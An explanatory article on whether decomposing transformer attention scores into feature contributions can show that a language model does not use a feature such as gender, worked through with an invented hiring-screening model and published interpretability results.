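# Can a decomposition of attention show that a language model does not use a feature?

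## What an attention head computes and what it means for a model not to use a feature

In language model auditing, an absence claim is the claim that a model, or part of it, does not use a given feature of its input on a stated range of inputs. The feature may be a word, a date, or the gender of the person a document describes. An auditor can gather evidence for such a claim from outside the model, by varying the input and comparing the outputs, or from inside, by examining the computation that turns the input into the output. The inside approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks. Much of this research concerns attention heads, the components that move information from one place in a text to another.

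The running example is an invented company that uses a language model to screen job applications. Each input contains an applicant's CV and reference letter and ends with the question of whether to invite the applicant to an interview. The model answers Yes or No. In one application, the letter contains the sentence "She led a team of six engineers", and the CV lists netball as a hobby. An auditor with access to the model's weights and answers wants to show that the model does not use the applicant's gender.

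### From text to answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The text then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. In Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the residual stream after layer ℓ appears as a plain sum:

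h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector for the token itself, Attn is the output of a layer's attention heads, and MLP is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which applies the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a raw number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The model assigns higher probabilities of coming next to tokens with higher logits.

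Only the logits of Yes and No matter in the hiring case. The margin is the Yes logit minus the No logit, and a positive margin means an invitation. The margin is more useful to track than the answer, because a shift too small to change one applicant's answer can change the answer for another applicant whose margin is near zero.

An MLP block does not move information between positions. The word "She" is in the middle of the letter and the model produces its answer at the end of the text, so the pronoun can affect the answer only through at least one attention head. Attention is therefore a sensible place to look for gender, and an auditor might hope that finding no use of gender there would show that the model does not use it.

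### What one head computes

Take a head at position i, and write x_i for the residual stream there. The head's calculation has five steps.

1. The head multiplies x_i by its query weights to get a query: q_i = W_Q x_i.
2. It multiplies the vector at each position j, up to and including i, by its key weights to get a key: k_j = W_K x_j.
3. The attention score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, scaled down: s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head, where d_head is the length of the query, often 64 or 128.
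4. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one: a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im).
5. The head multiplies each x_j by its value weights to get a value, v_j = W_V x_j, mixes the values in proportion to the attention weights, and multiplies the mixture by its output weights: o_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j. It adds o_i to the residual stream at position i.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the four weight matrices act only in pairs. Substituting the queries and keys into the score, and the values into the output, gives

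s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

o_i = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

The query-key matrix W_QK sets where the head attends, and the output-value matrix W_OV sets what it copies from the positions it attends to. Their paper omits the scaling factor, the bias terms and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before each layer uses them. Researchers can fold layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights, except for a scale factor that varies with the input.

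Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating W_QK and W_OV separately. They imagine running the model once, recording every head's attention weights, and then running it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model like the ones they studied, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. W_QK contributes only through the recorded weights, and everything else the heads do goes through W_OV.

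Each head also reads from only a small subspace of the residual stream. By the 2021 paper's estimate, d_head is typically between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's width, so a head can easily have no significant interaction with what other components have written. Most heads should respond weakly or not at all to most features, so a null result for gender on one head is unsurprising even if the model uses gender heavily elsewhere.

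Because of the softmax, a head's attention weight on the word "She" depends on every word's score, and it falls when another word's score rises. A statement about scores therefore does not automatically hold for weights, or vice versa.

### Features as directions, and superposition

The formulas operate on vectors, while the auditor's question is about a property of an applicant. To connect them, one needs an account of how a vector represents a property. The usual account, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail, is that features correspond to directions. If the features present in a text have strengths c_1, c_2 and so on, and each has its own direction d_1, d_2 and so on, then the vector is the sum

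x = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + …

Gender is one of the oldest examples. Researchers found a gender direction in word embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to single words, by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". Adding this difference to the vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

Barez and colleagues call this linear picture a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which models represent things nonlinearly or spread them over several interacting subspaces. They also warn against assuming that one direction is a model's only representation of a feature. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways. Similarly, an auditor who shows that a head does not use one gender direction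 has not ruled out that it uses another.

Barez and colleagues adopt a definition in which a feature is a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects it. Under that definition, a property that the model stores but never uses would not count as a feature, which makes the definition hard to use when asking whether a model uses a feature. It is clearer to distinguish input features from dictionary features. An input feature is a property of the text, such as the applicant's gender. A dictionary feature is a direction that a researcher has found with a sparse dictionary and has taken to stand for some property. A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. A dictionary feature labelled "female person" is a researcher's best estimate of which direction represents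 the input feature.

The list of directions is long because of superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. Storing features along these overlapping directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too. In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks, including one trained to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, this network kept the five most important and dropped the others. With rarer features, it also stored extra ones along overlapping directions, since rare features are seldom active at the same time and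 a nonlinear output step can filter out small amounts of interference.

It is less certain that large language models use superposition. Barez and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis with much suggestive evidence, and point out that something else could cause neurons to respond to several unrelated concepts. If the hypothesis is right, the gender direction will overlap slightly with the directions of many other features, so an auditor who calculates gender's share of an attention score will get a small nonzero number even for a head that does nothing with gender.

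### Encoded and used

A model encodes a feature when someone can recover it from the model's internal vectors. It uses the feature when changing the feature, and nothing else, would change the model's output. The standard tool for testing whether a model encodes a feature is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from the vectors. If a probe correctly predicted the applicant's gender from the residual stream at the final position 95% of the time, the auditor would know that the information was present there, but not whether it affects the margin.

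In practice, how well a probe detects a property can differ from how much the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in BERT's vectors, then removed the direction it found by projection. They repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they passed the resulting vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how much its predictions worsened. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

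A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with about 85% accuracy, against 59% for a constant guess, so BERT encoded phrase boundaries. Yet removing them barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while the random control lowered it by less than five points. Across all six properties tested, the probe's accuracy did not correlate with the damage done by removal. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also distinguishes what a representation encodes from what the model uses, and assigns the question of use to causal methods.

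The phrase-boundary result appears to show that BERT does not use a feature, but it covers only the last stage of the network and only words that BERT could see. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier. When they masked the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, and removing phrase-end information lowered it to 56.19%. Both drops are small but larger than the drop in the random control, so BERT probably makes slight use of phrase boundaries when words are masked.

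### Stated and inferred gender

An application can state the applicant's gender, through a pronoun or a title such as "Ms", or imply it through details that correlate with gender. Suppose nearly everyone in this company's applicant pool who lists netball is a woman. A model that has learned this correlation can use a mention of netball to represent the applicant as a woman, even if the company removes every pronoun from the letter.

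Netball might lower the margin in either of two ways. The model might infer from it that the applicant is a woman and then count that against her. Or it might give less credit for netball than for rugby without representing gender at all. Women would do worse in both cases, but only the first involves a gender feature that an auditor could find. In the second, the model uses a sports feature that correlates with gender in the outside world, so even a perfect search of the model for gender could find nothing. A claim that the model "does not use gender" is ambiguous until its author says whether it covers stated gender, inferred gender, or any detail correlated with gender.

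### Four absence claims

The auditor could mean at least four different things by the claim, and each has its own kind of counterexample.

| Claim | What it asserts about the hiring model | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-head claim | The attention scores of one named head do not depend on gender | One application in which a change of gender changes that head's scores |
| All-heads claim | No head's attention scores depend on gender | One head and one application for which they do |
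| Route claim | No path through heads, MLP layers and residual stream carries gender to the margin | One path on which altering the model's representation of gender moves the margin |
| Decision claim | The margin stays the same when the applicant's gender changes | One pair of applications, for the same person as a woman and as a man, with different margins |

The table lists claims an auditor could make, from the one that implies least about the decision to the one that implies most. An applicant cares about the bottom row, but a decomposition of attention scores bears most directly on the top one. One such decomposition is the query-key attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which writes a score as a sum of contributions from pairs of features. Inferring the bottom claim from the top one takes three steps, and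 any of them can fail.

Showing that one head does not use a feature does not show that no head uses it, because one head can substitute for another. Elhage and colleagues noted in their 2021 framework that a head may have a weight of zero on some connection because another head attends to the same token and does the same job. Kamath and colleagues had to suppress a feature in many heads of Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku to change its output. They suspect that later heads made up for the disabled ones, because when they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many interventions produced the same effect.

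Even the all-heads claim does not cover W_OV. Suppose a head attends from the final position of the application to two earlier words, "She" and "engineers". Its W_QK responds to pronouns of any gender, so the pronoun's score is 2 whether the application has "She" or "He", and the score of "engineers" is 0. The softmax then gives either pronoun a weight of e² / (e² + 1), about 0.88. Suppose also that W_OV maps the female end of the gender direction to −0.5 on the margin and the male end to +0.5. If we ignore what the head copies from "engineers", it adds −0.44 to the margin for a woman and +0.44 for a man. If the rest of the application contributes 0.3, the woman's margin is −0.14, which gives a No, and the man's is 0.74, which gives a Yes. Gender has changed the decision without changing any attention score, in this head or any other.

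The gap between the route claim and the decision claim is different. A transformer is a fixed calculation, so if two applications differ only in a pronoun, their margins can differ only if something carried that difference from the pronoun to the end. For a change that small, a route claim that covered every path would imply the decision claim. But an applicant who listed netball might well have listed rugby if she were a man. If the model gives less credit for netball as such than for rugby, the margin changes when gender changes along with everything that usually accompanies it, even though no route carries gender. The decision claim therefore has to specify how much else should change with gender.

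The claims lower in the table also don't imply the ones above them. In models slightly larger than those of their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model produce the right pronoun or verb form. A screening model that can also write summaries needs a similar mechanism to produce phrases like "her experience". Its attention scores may depend on gender in a dozen heads while the margin never changes. An auditor who insisted on the all-heads claim would reject such a model for using gender to choose pronouns. Two routes can also carry gender to the margin with opposite signs and cancel, in which case the decision claim is true on those applications and the route claim is false.

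### Every route and every input

To prove that the model uses gender, the auditor needs only one pair of applications, or one route, on which gender makes a difference. An absence claim covers every input in its scope, and the route claim also covers every path, so no list of examples in which gender makes no difference can complete the proof. Barez and colleagues conclude from this that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present, and they count verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that require examining the mechanism.

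Examining the mechanism can establish something for every text, which testing sample applications cannot do. Let g be the gender direction. If W_QK g = 0 and gᵀ W_QK = 0, then the component of the residual stream along g contributes nothing to the dot product of query and key in that head, on either the query side or the key side. (It can still slightly change the scale of the vectors through layer normalisation.) But this result holds for only one head and one direction, and the model could still use gender by another route. Barez and colleagues also note that an analysis may find a real causal pathway without finding all the others that contribute to the same behaviour.

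Most analyses of attention lack even this generality, because they start from particular texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., May 2026) presents a tool for examining heads across a broad range of text, and reports that a head's behaviour there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which earlier research had studied for its role in counting line width, also does two other things, one of which involves years. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece back to the first. The attention weights and feature attributions on individual examples were consistent with the head doing this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but testing each year showed that it attends strongly only up to 1986. Someone who had tested it only on the years 1987 to 1999 would have seen no strong attention and might have wrongly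 reported that the head does not respond to years.

The same paper has an example of how hard it is to list the routes. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in the phrase "we've had a real laugh". Nothing about the word "a" accounts for this. Luger and colleagues traced it to an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia features into the residual stream at "a", where the later head read them. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. In the hiring case, an earlier head may similarly have copied the applicant's gender from "She" or "netball" to a comma or to the word "team". An auditor who computes attention scores only for the words that mention gender would then miss what a later head reads from the comma or from "team".

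A careful claim that a model does not use a feature therefore states its scope, such as applications in English of up to two pages, with gender stated by pronoun. A narrower scope makes the claim easier to support but less useful to applicants whose files fall outside it. How much confidence a given number of clean tests justifies within that scope is a statistical question. The claim also has to specify which parts of the model it covers. An auditor can check the claim "Head 7 in layer 12 does not respond to this gender direction" against the weights. The claim "The model does not use gender" is much broader, because it covers every head and MLP layer, every direction in which the model might represent gender, and every position to which an earlier layer might have copied it.

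## How to split a head's attention scores into contributions from features

To check a single-head claim, an auditor has to know what produced the head's attention scores. If the head gives "She" a high score when it reads from the end of the application, the cause may be the pronoun's gender, the mere fact that it is a pronoun, or something an earlier layer added at that position. Kamath and colleagues separate these causes by writing the residual-stream vector at each of the two positions as a sum of labelled parts and multiplying the two sums together.

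### Multiplying out the score

The method needs a sparse dictionary for the residual stream at the head's layer. For each position i, the dictionary gives

x_i = Σ_f a_f(i) d_f + b + e_i

Here d_f is the direction of dictionary feature f, and a_f(i) is its strength at position i, which is zero for most features. The vector b is a bias that the dictionary adds at every position. The error term e_i is whatever the features and the bias leave out, so the equation is exact. Substituting it for both vectors in x_iᵀ W_QK x_j and multiplying out gives nine kinds of term:

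| Query side | Paired with key-side feature f′ | Paired with key-side bias | Paired with key-side error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature f | a_f(i) a_f′(j) d_fᵀ W_QK d_f′ | a_f(i) d_fᵀ W_QK b | a_f(i) d_fᵀ W_QK e_j |
| Bias | a_f′(j) bᵀ W_QK d_f′ | bᵀ W_QK b | bᵀ W_QK e_j |
| Error | a_f′(j) e_iᵀ W_QK d_f′ | e_iᵀ W_QK b | e_iᵀ W_QK e_j |

The attention score is the sum of all these terms divided by √d_head. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 52 components on each side and 2,704 terms. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the labels of the largest. An auditor with a dictionary feature for gender would instead pick out every term that contains that feature, at most 103 of the 2,704, and check whether they are all zero.

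Checking only whether gender features pair with other gender features can miss ways a head uses gender. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue", and Kamath and colleagues found several independent pairings behind the attention involved. "Mary" features on the query side paired with key-side features for the word after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle paired with each other. The query-side bias also paired with general name features on the key side. The bias is the same at every position, so this pairing raises the scores of names whatever the current word is. A head in the hiring model could favour words about women in the same way, without any gender feature at the final position.

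Terms can also have opposite signs. When the model judges whether a banana is yellow, the pairing of "banana" and "yellow" raises the attention score in some heads and lowers it in others. Suppose that within a single head, gender paired with a feature for the interview question contributes +0.8 and gender paired with the bias contributes −0.8. Gender's total is then zero on that application. On another application, where the question feature is half as strong, the total is −0.4. An auditor who reports only totals may therefore conclude from the first application that the head does not use gender, when the two contributions happened to cancel.

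Any gender information that the dictionary failed to capture is in the error terms, which have no labels, so the list will not show it as gender. Kamath and colleagues had this problem when they traced how the model recognises 1945 as the year the Second World War ended. Part of the computation passed through the dictionary's errors, and they could not follow it further.

### Splitting by singular values

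A dictionary is costly to train, and its labels are researchers' interpretations. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple pieces, needs only the head's weights:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

The directions u_k are at right angles to one another, and so are the directions v_k. Each singular value σ_k scales its term, and by convention the terms are listed from the largest σ_k to the smallest. A term is large when the query-side vector points along u_k, the key-side vector points along v_k, and σ_k is not too small. At most d_head terms have a nonzero σ_k, and they add up to exactly the score. But the directions have no labels, so the auditor still has to find out which of them respond to gender.

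Franco and Crovella (2024) found in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that a few of these terms usually account for a score. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each score, they set aside as noise the largest group of terms that summed to zero or less. Typically 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three.

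One explanation is that the singular vectors line up with the features the head responds to. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a toy network with 20 known features in 10 dimensions. They trained its one attention head to attend when a particular feature was present at the query position and another at the key position. After training, W_QK had a single large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value matched the two features. They proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Features in GPT-2 are not spread evenly, but with toy features about as uneven, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

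The match was worse for low-priority features. When Franco and colleagues gave the toy head more feature pairs than it had dimensions, training put all the lowest-priority pairs on the direction with the smallest singular value. If gender only slightly affected a head's attention scores in the hiring model, gender might likewise share a direction with several unrelated features, so no single term would isolate it.

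Dropping the small singular values to shorten the list would often remove the terms that matter most in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Franco and colleagues decomposed the difference between one position's score and the average of the others, since attention depends on how scores compare. Typically one to four terms were enough to reproduce this difference, and the largest contributions often came from among the smallest singular values. The concentration in a few terms disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. Each term multiplies a singular value by two projections, so a singular value of 0.5 with projections of 3 and 4 contributes 6, while a singular value of 10 with projections of 0.1 and 0.2 contributes 0.2.

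*SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the terms by the singular value multiplied by a measure of how much real tokens vary along the two directions. This ranking takes account of the projections, and it identifies many directions that a model can do without. In selected layers of RoBERTa-base, removing more than half of the average head's directions lowered F1 on question answering, an accuracy score out of 100, by only 0.16 points.

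Such a ranking could still discard gender. Suppose the gender direction is active at one word in 500 and another direction at every second word, both with strength 1. Their variances across words are about 0.002 and 0.25. With equal singular values and equal variation on the query side, gender would score about eleven times lower, because its direction is active at so few words in an application. A small average loss on question answering also doesn't show that the discarded directions are irrelevant to a decision about one applicant.

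### Splitting by contrast

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property and search for it in the head's queries and keys. For each query q, they take one key k₊ that matches the query in that property and another key k₋ that does not, with other relevant properties held fixed. They then compute

ΔC = E[q k₊ᵀ] − E[q k₋ᵀ]

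where E is the average over many examples and q kᵀ is a table of the products of every query coordinate with every key coordinate. Subtracting the averages removes what the two conditions have in common. The singular vectors of ΔC give the directions in which the head compares the property, and the number of sizeable singular values shows how many dimensions the comparison takes up.

The first test of the method was a task with known answers. A single attention head receives 16 vectors, each containing two hidden codes and one of ten labels, called the payload. It also receives a selector vector containing the codes of one of the 16, and must attend to the matching vector and output its payload. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both codes as long as they fitted into the head together. When the head was too small, the head stored the codes in overlapping directions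 and the method no longer separated them properly. In a head with enough room, swapping both codes between two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other. Swapping random directions had much less effect.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out members of a category from a list, such as the fruits in a list of fruits, animals and vehicles. For each of five categories, the contrast was one-dimensional. Swapping the category coordinates of two words moved some, but not all, of the attention between them, which suggests these heads also use features the method did not capture. Similar experiments on Qwen3-4B Instruct gave further evidence that the recovered directions influence attention.

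They also measured how much of each attention score they could not explain. In prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes and ask where one of them is, the model can use the object's place in the order or its identity. In Llama, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. The researchers split each score into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and in their worked example the remainder was clearly not zero. The remainder contains everything they did not contrast. If an auditor contrasted only stated gender, any effect of inferred gender on the head's scores could be in the remainder.

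The split also depends on the order in which the researcher removes the sets of directions. If two sets overlap, the shared portion counts towards the one removed first. For example, if the researcher removed the pronoun part before the gender part, the overlap would count towards pronouns, and gender's contribution could look smaller than if it had been removed first.

For the hiring model, k₊ and k₋ could be the keys for "She" and "He" in otherwise identical letters, with the same query. The sum of the diagonal of ΔC is then the average difference between their scores, before division by √d_head. This average can be zero even if the head responds to gender. For example, it is zero if the head scores "She" 0.5 higher than "He" in applications for nursing posts and 0.5 lower in applications for engineering posts, and there are equal numbers of each.

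### Normalisation, word position and competition

The formulas above leave out several steps that real heads perform, including layer normalisation. This step divides each vector by a scale factor that depends on the whole vector, so the contributions of its parts no longer simply add up. Kamath and colleagues replace it with a linear version before multiplying out. One way is to fix the scale factor at its value for the text in question. But the scale factor depends partly on gender. If gender makes up 1% of the vector's squared length, removing it changes the scale factor by about 0.5%, which slightly changes the attention scores even in a head that does not read gender.

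GPT-2 small also adds fixed vectors b_Q and b_K to its queries and keys. As Franco and Crovella write it out, the score before scaling has four parts:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + b_Qᵀ b_K

The terms that contain b_K are the same for every key position j. The softmax cancels any amount added equally to every score, so gender at the query position cannot affect attention through b_K. The term b_Qᵀ W_K x_j does vary with j, so it can make a head favour gendered words regardless of the query. An auditor who decomposed only x_iᵀ W_QK x_j would miss this effect.

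Many newer models use rotary position encoding. The head divides the query and the key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the position, with a different speed for each pair. If R is the rotation for the distance between the two positions, the score is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K x_j / √d_head

A pair of features can therefore contribute nothing at one distance and a lot at another. If the query part is (1, 0) and the key part is (0, 1), their product is zero, but after a quarter turn it is 1 or −1. A zero computed from the plain W_QK therefore shows only that the pair contributes nothing at distance zero. In a toy head with rotary encoding, Franco and colleagues found that training used the slowly rotating coordinates for features whose effect should not depend on distance. The rotation in those coordinates changes little over the toy's 16 positions.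 An auditor cannot assume that a real head handles gender the same way, and has to compute the term at every distance that occurs in the applications.

Rotation acts on the query and key after the head has multiplied the residual stream by W_Q and W_K. As Sanyal and colleagues point out, it therefore cannot make the head's attention scores depend on an input direction that those matrices map to zero.

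These contributions explain a position's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find the important negative contributions elsewhere in the text. An auditor who checked only the gender terms for "She" could therefore miss a gender term for "netball" that changes the weight on both words.

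Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for position by building biases and rotations into the token vectors, so that a single W_QK serves every pair of positions. They then split the vectors along the singular directions of W_QK and rank the pieces by their effect on the attention weight, taking all competing positions into account. They remove the most influential pieces one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. One of their test tasks was choosing a gendered pronoun. The method suits finding what drives attention, but it is less suitable for showing that a feature is unused. Because it stops once the weight is low enough, a gender direction missing from its list may still contribute to the weight.

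### A head that ignores gender exactly

An invented head with very few dimensions can show what an exact zero looks like. Its residual stream has four dimensions, one for each of four features. Gender is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The other three features are pronoun, leadership and question, the last of which is active where the model has to answer. The dictionary is perfect, with no bias and no error term. The head has two dimensions, so W_Q and W_K have two rows each:

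W_Q: (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1)

W_K: (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0)

Multiplying them gives W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K:

| Query-side feature | Key: gender | Key: pronoun | Key: leadership | Key: question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pronoun | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Leadership | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The applicant is a woman, and an earlier head has copied her gender to the final position, where the vector is (1, 0, 0, 2). The vector for "She" is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the vector for "led" is (0, 0, 1, 0). The query is (2, 2), and the keys for "She" and "led" are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the dot products are 2 and 4. Dividing by √2 gives scores of 1.41 and 2.83. If these are the only two words the head can attend to, the softmax gives "She" a weight of 0.20 and "led" a weight of 0.80.

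The dot product of 2 for "She" has four terms, one for each pair of active features:

- gender with gender: 1 × 1 × 0 = 0
- gender with pronoun: 1 × 1 × 0 = 0
- question with gender: 2 × 1 × 0 = 0
- question with pronoun: 2 × 1 × 1 = 2

For a man, the final vector is (−1, 0, 0, 2) and the vector for "He" is (−1, 1, 0, 0). The query and both keys are the same as before, so the scores and weights are too.

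The zeros in the gender column follow from W_K alone. Let g be the gender direction, and suppose that W_K g = 0. Take any vector y and add any amount c of gender to it:

W_K (y + c g) = W_K y + c W_K g = W_K y

The key does not change, so gender on the key side cannot affect the match with any query, whatever W_Q is and whatever text produced the query. This is a stronger result than a zero attribution on one example. It also covers gender information that a dictionary leaves in the error term, if that information lies along g. It holds at every distance under rotary encoding, because rotating a zero vector leaves it zero. Gender at the key position can still affect the score only through the scale factor in layer normalisation.

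Checking that W_QK g = 0 is a slightly weaker test than checking that W_K g = 0. W_QK g can be zero when W_K g is not, if every query that W_Q can produce is orthogonal to W_K g. In a rotary model, a rotation could then turn the key so that it is no longer orthogonal to those queries.

The query side needs its own condition, W_Q g = 0, because checking only the key side can miss a large effect of gender. Suppose the second row of W_Q were (1, 1, 0, 1) instead of (0, 1, 0, 1). The gender column of W_QK would still contain only zeros, but the query would be (2, 3) for a woman and (2, 1) for a man. The score of "led" would be 4.24 for the woman and 1.41 for the man, and its attention weight would be 0.94 for the woman and 0.50 for the man.

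### How many directions a layer can ignore

An exact zero contribution to one head's attention scores is weak evidence that the model does not use a feature, because most of the residual stream has no effect on any given head's scores. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64. A head's key matrix therefore has 64 rows and 768 columns, and it maps at least 768 − 64 = 704 independent directions to zero. The query matrix has the same shape, so both matrices map at least 768 − 128 = 640 of the same independent directions to zero.

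An arbitrary direction will usually still affect a head's keys. In GPT-2 small, a given key matrix reads 64 of the 768 dimensions, so a random direction has, on average, one twelfth of its squared length in them. A direction has no effect on the keys only if it lies entirely in the other 704 dimensions.

In general, the 12 heads in a layer together read every direction on the key side. Stacking their key matrices gives a matrix with 12 × 64 = 768 rows and 768 columns. A square matrix maps a nonzero direction to zero only if its rows are linearly dependent, and almost any small change to the weights would remove such a dependence. If gender lies entirely in the 64 dimensions that the key matrices of 11 heads map to zero, the twelfth head reads it. If query matrices are counted too, six heads are enough to cover the residual stream, since each head then contributes 128 rows and 6 × 128 = 768.

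Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head. Suppose a model has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, 32 query heads of 128 dimensions and 8 key heads of the same size. The key matrices of one layer then have only 8 × 128 = 1,024 rows in total, so at least 3,072 dimensions of the residual stream have no effect on any key in that layer. Gender could be represented entirely within those dimensions. But the layer's 32 query matrices still have 4,096 rows in total and in general read every direction. The key matrices of four layers together also have 4,096 rows, so in general they read every direction too.

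In both kinds of model, exact zeros can support the claim about a single head but generally not the claim about all heads. To defend the all-heads claim, an auditor would have to show either that the remaining gender contributions are too small to matter, or that the heads that read the gender direction never process a query or key that would make it affect their attention.

### Reading weights and reading examples

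In a query-key attribution, the factor d_fᵀ W_QK d_f′ depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary, so it is the same for every text, ignoring normalisation and position. The strengths a_f(i) and a_f′(j) depend on the text. A term for the gender feature can therefore be zero on an application simply because the other feature in the pair was not active there.

Attributions can also miss a limit on what a head responds to. The years head that Luger and colleagues studied attends strongly only for years up to 1986. Attributions on individual examples paired a key-side feature for the token "1" with a query-side feature for the year's last three digits, but these pairs did not reveal the cut-off.

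The weights might have shown the cut-off without any prompts. If the dictionary has a separate feature for each three-digit ending, one could compute the weight between each of these features and the feature for "1" and check whether it drops after 986. This would miss a cut-off that came from competition in the softmax, because the weight between two features does not include the scores of other positions.

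Luger and colleagues did read feature weights directly elsewhere in their study. In a head that helps to select answers, they multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the key weights and looked for features that ended up close to it. These features marked other kinds of relevant content, although they were almost at right angles to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. Another head attends from a country to a city that does not belong there. In sentences that placed five cities in one country when one of them was foreign, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. Countries and their own cities had an average cosine similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream, but the average between the country's query and the cities' keys was −0.47. An auditor therefore cannot tell how a head will combine gender with another feature from how close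 the two are in the residual stream.

Reading the entries for a single feature is feasible even with a very large dictionary. Luger and colleagues used one with 10 million features, which gives 100 trillion ordered pairs per head, but only about 20 million of these include a given feature such as gender. Deciding which entries matter is harder. Some pairs never occur in practice. For example, in the head that selects answers, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. Other entries may be interference weights, which are nonzero only because feature directions overlap.

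## Why a small contribution can belong to a feature the model uses

The terms of a query-key attribution add up to the same attention score whichever dictionary an auditor uses. The dictionary only determines how that score is divided among the labels. For the same head and the same application, the terms labelled "female person" might sum to 0.9 with one dictionary and to zero with another. A small gender term is therefore evidence about the head only if the labelled direction matches the model's representation of gender. The match can fail because the dictionary has no feature for gender, splits gender over many features, leaves it in the error term, or has a gender direction that is slightly wrong.

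### No feature for gender

Training pushes a dictionary to reconstruct vectors accurately on average, and a feature that is active in few texts hardly affects the average, so a dictionary can miss it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built vectors of 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four standard types of dictionary with 3,200 features each. When some directions were far rarer than others, as in real text, every type explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, but three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

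Rarity was only part of the problem. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9% of them, but another type found a close match for only 3.

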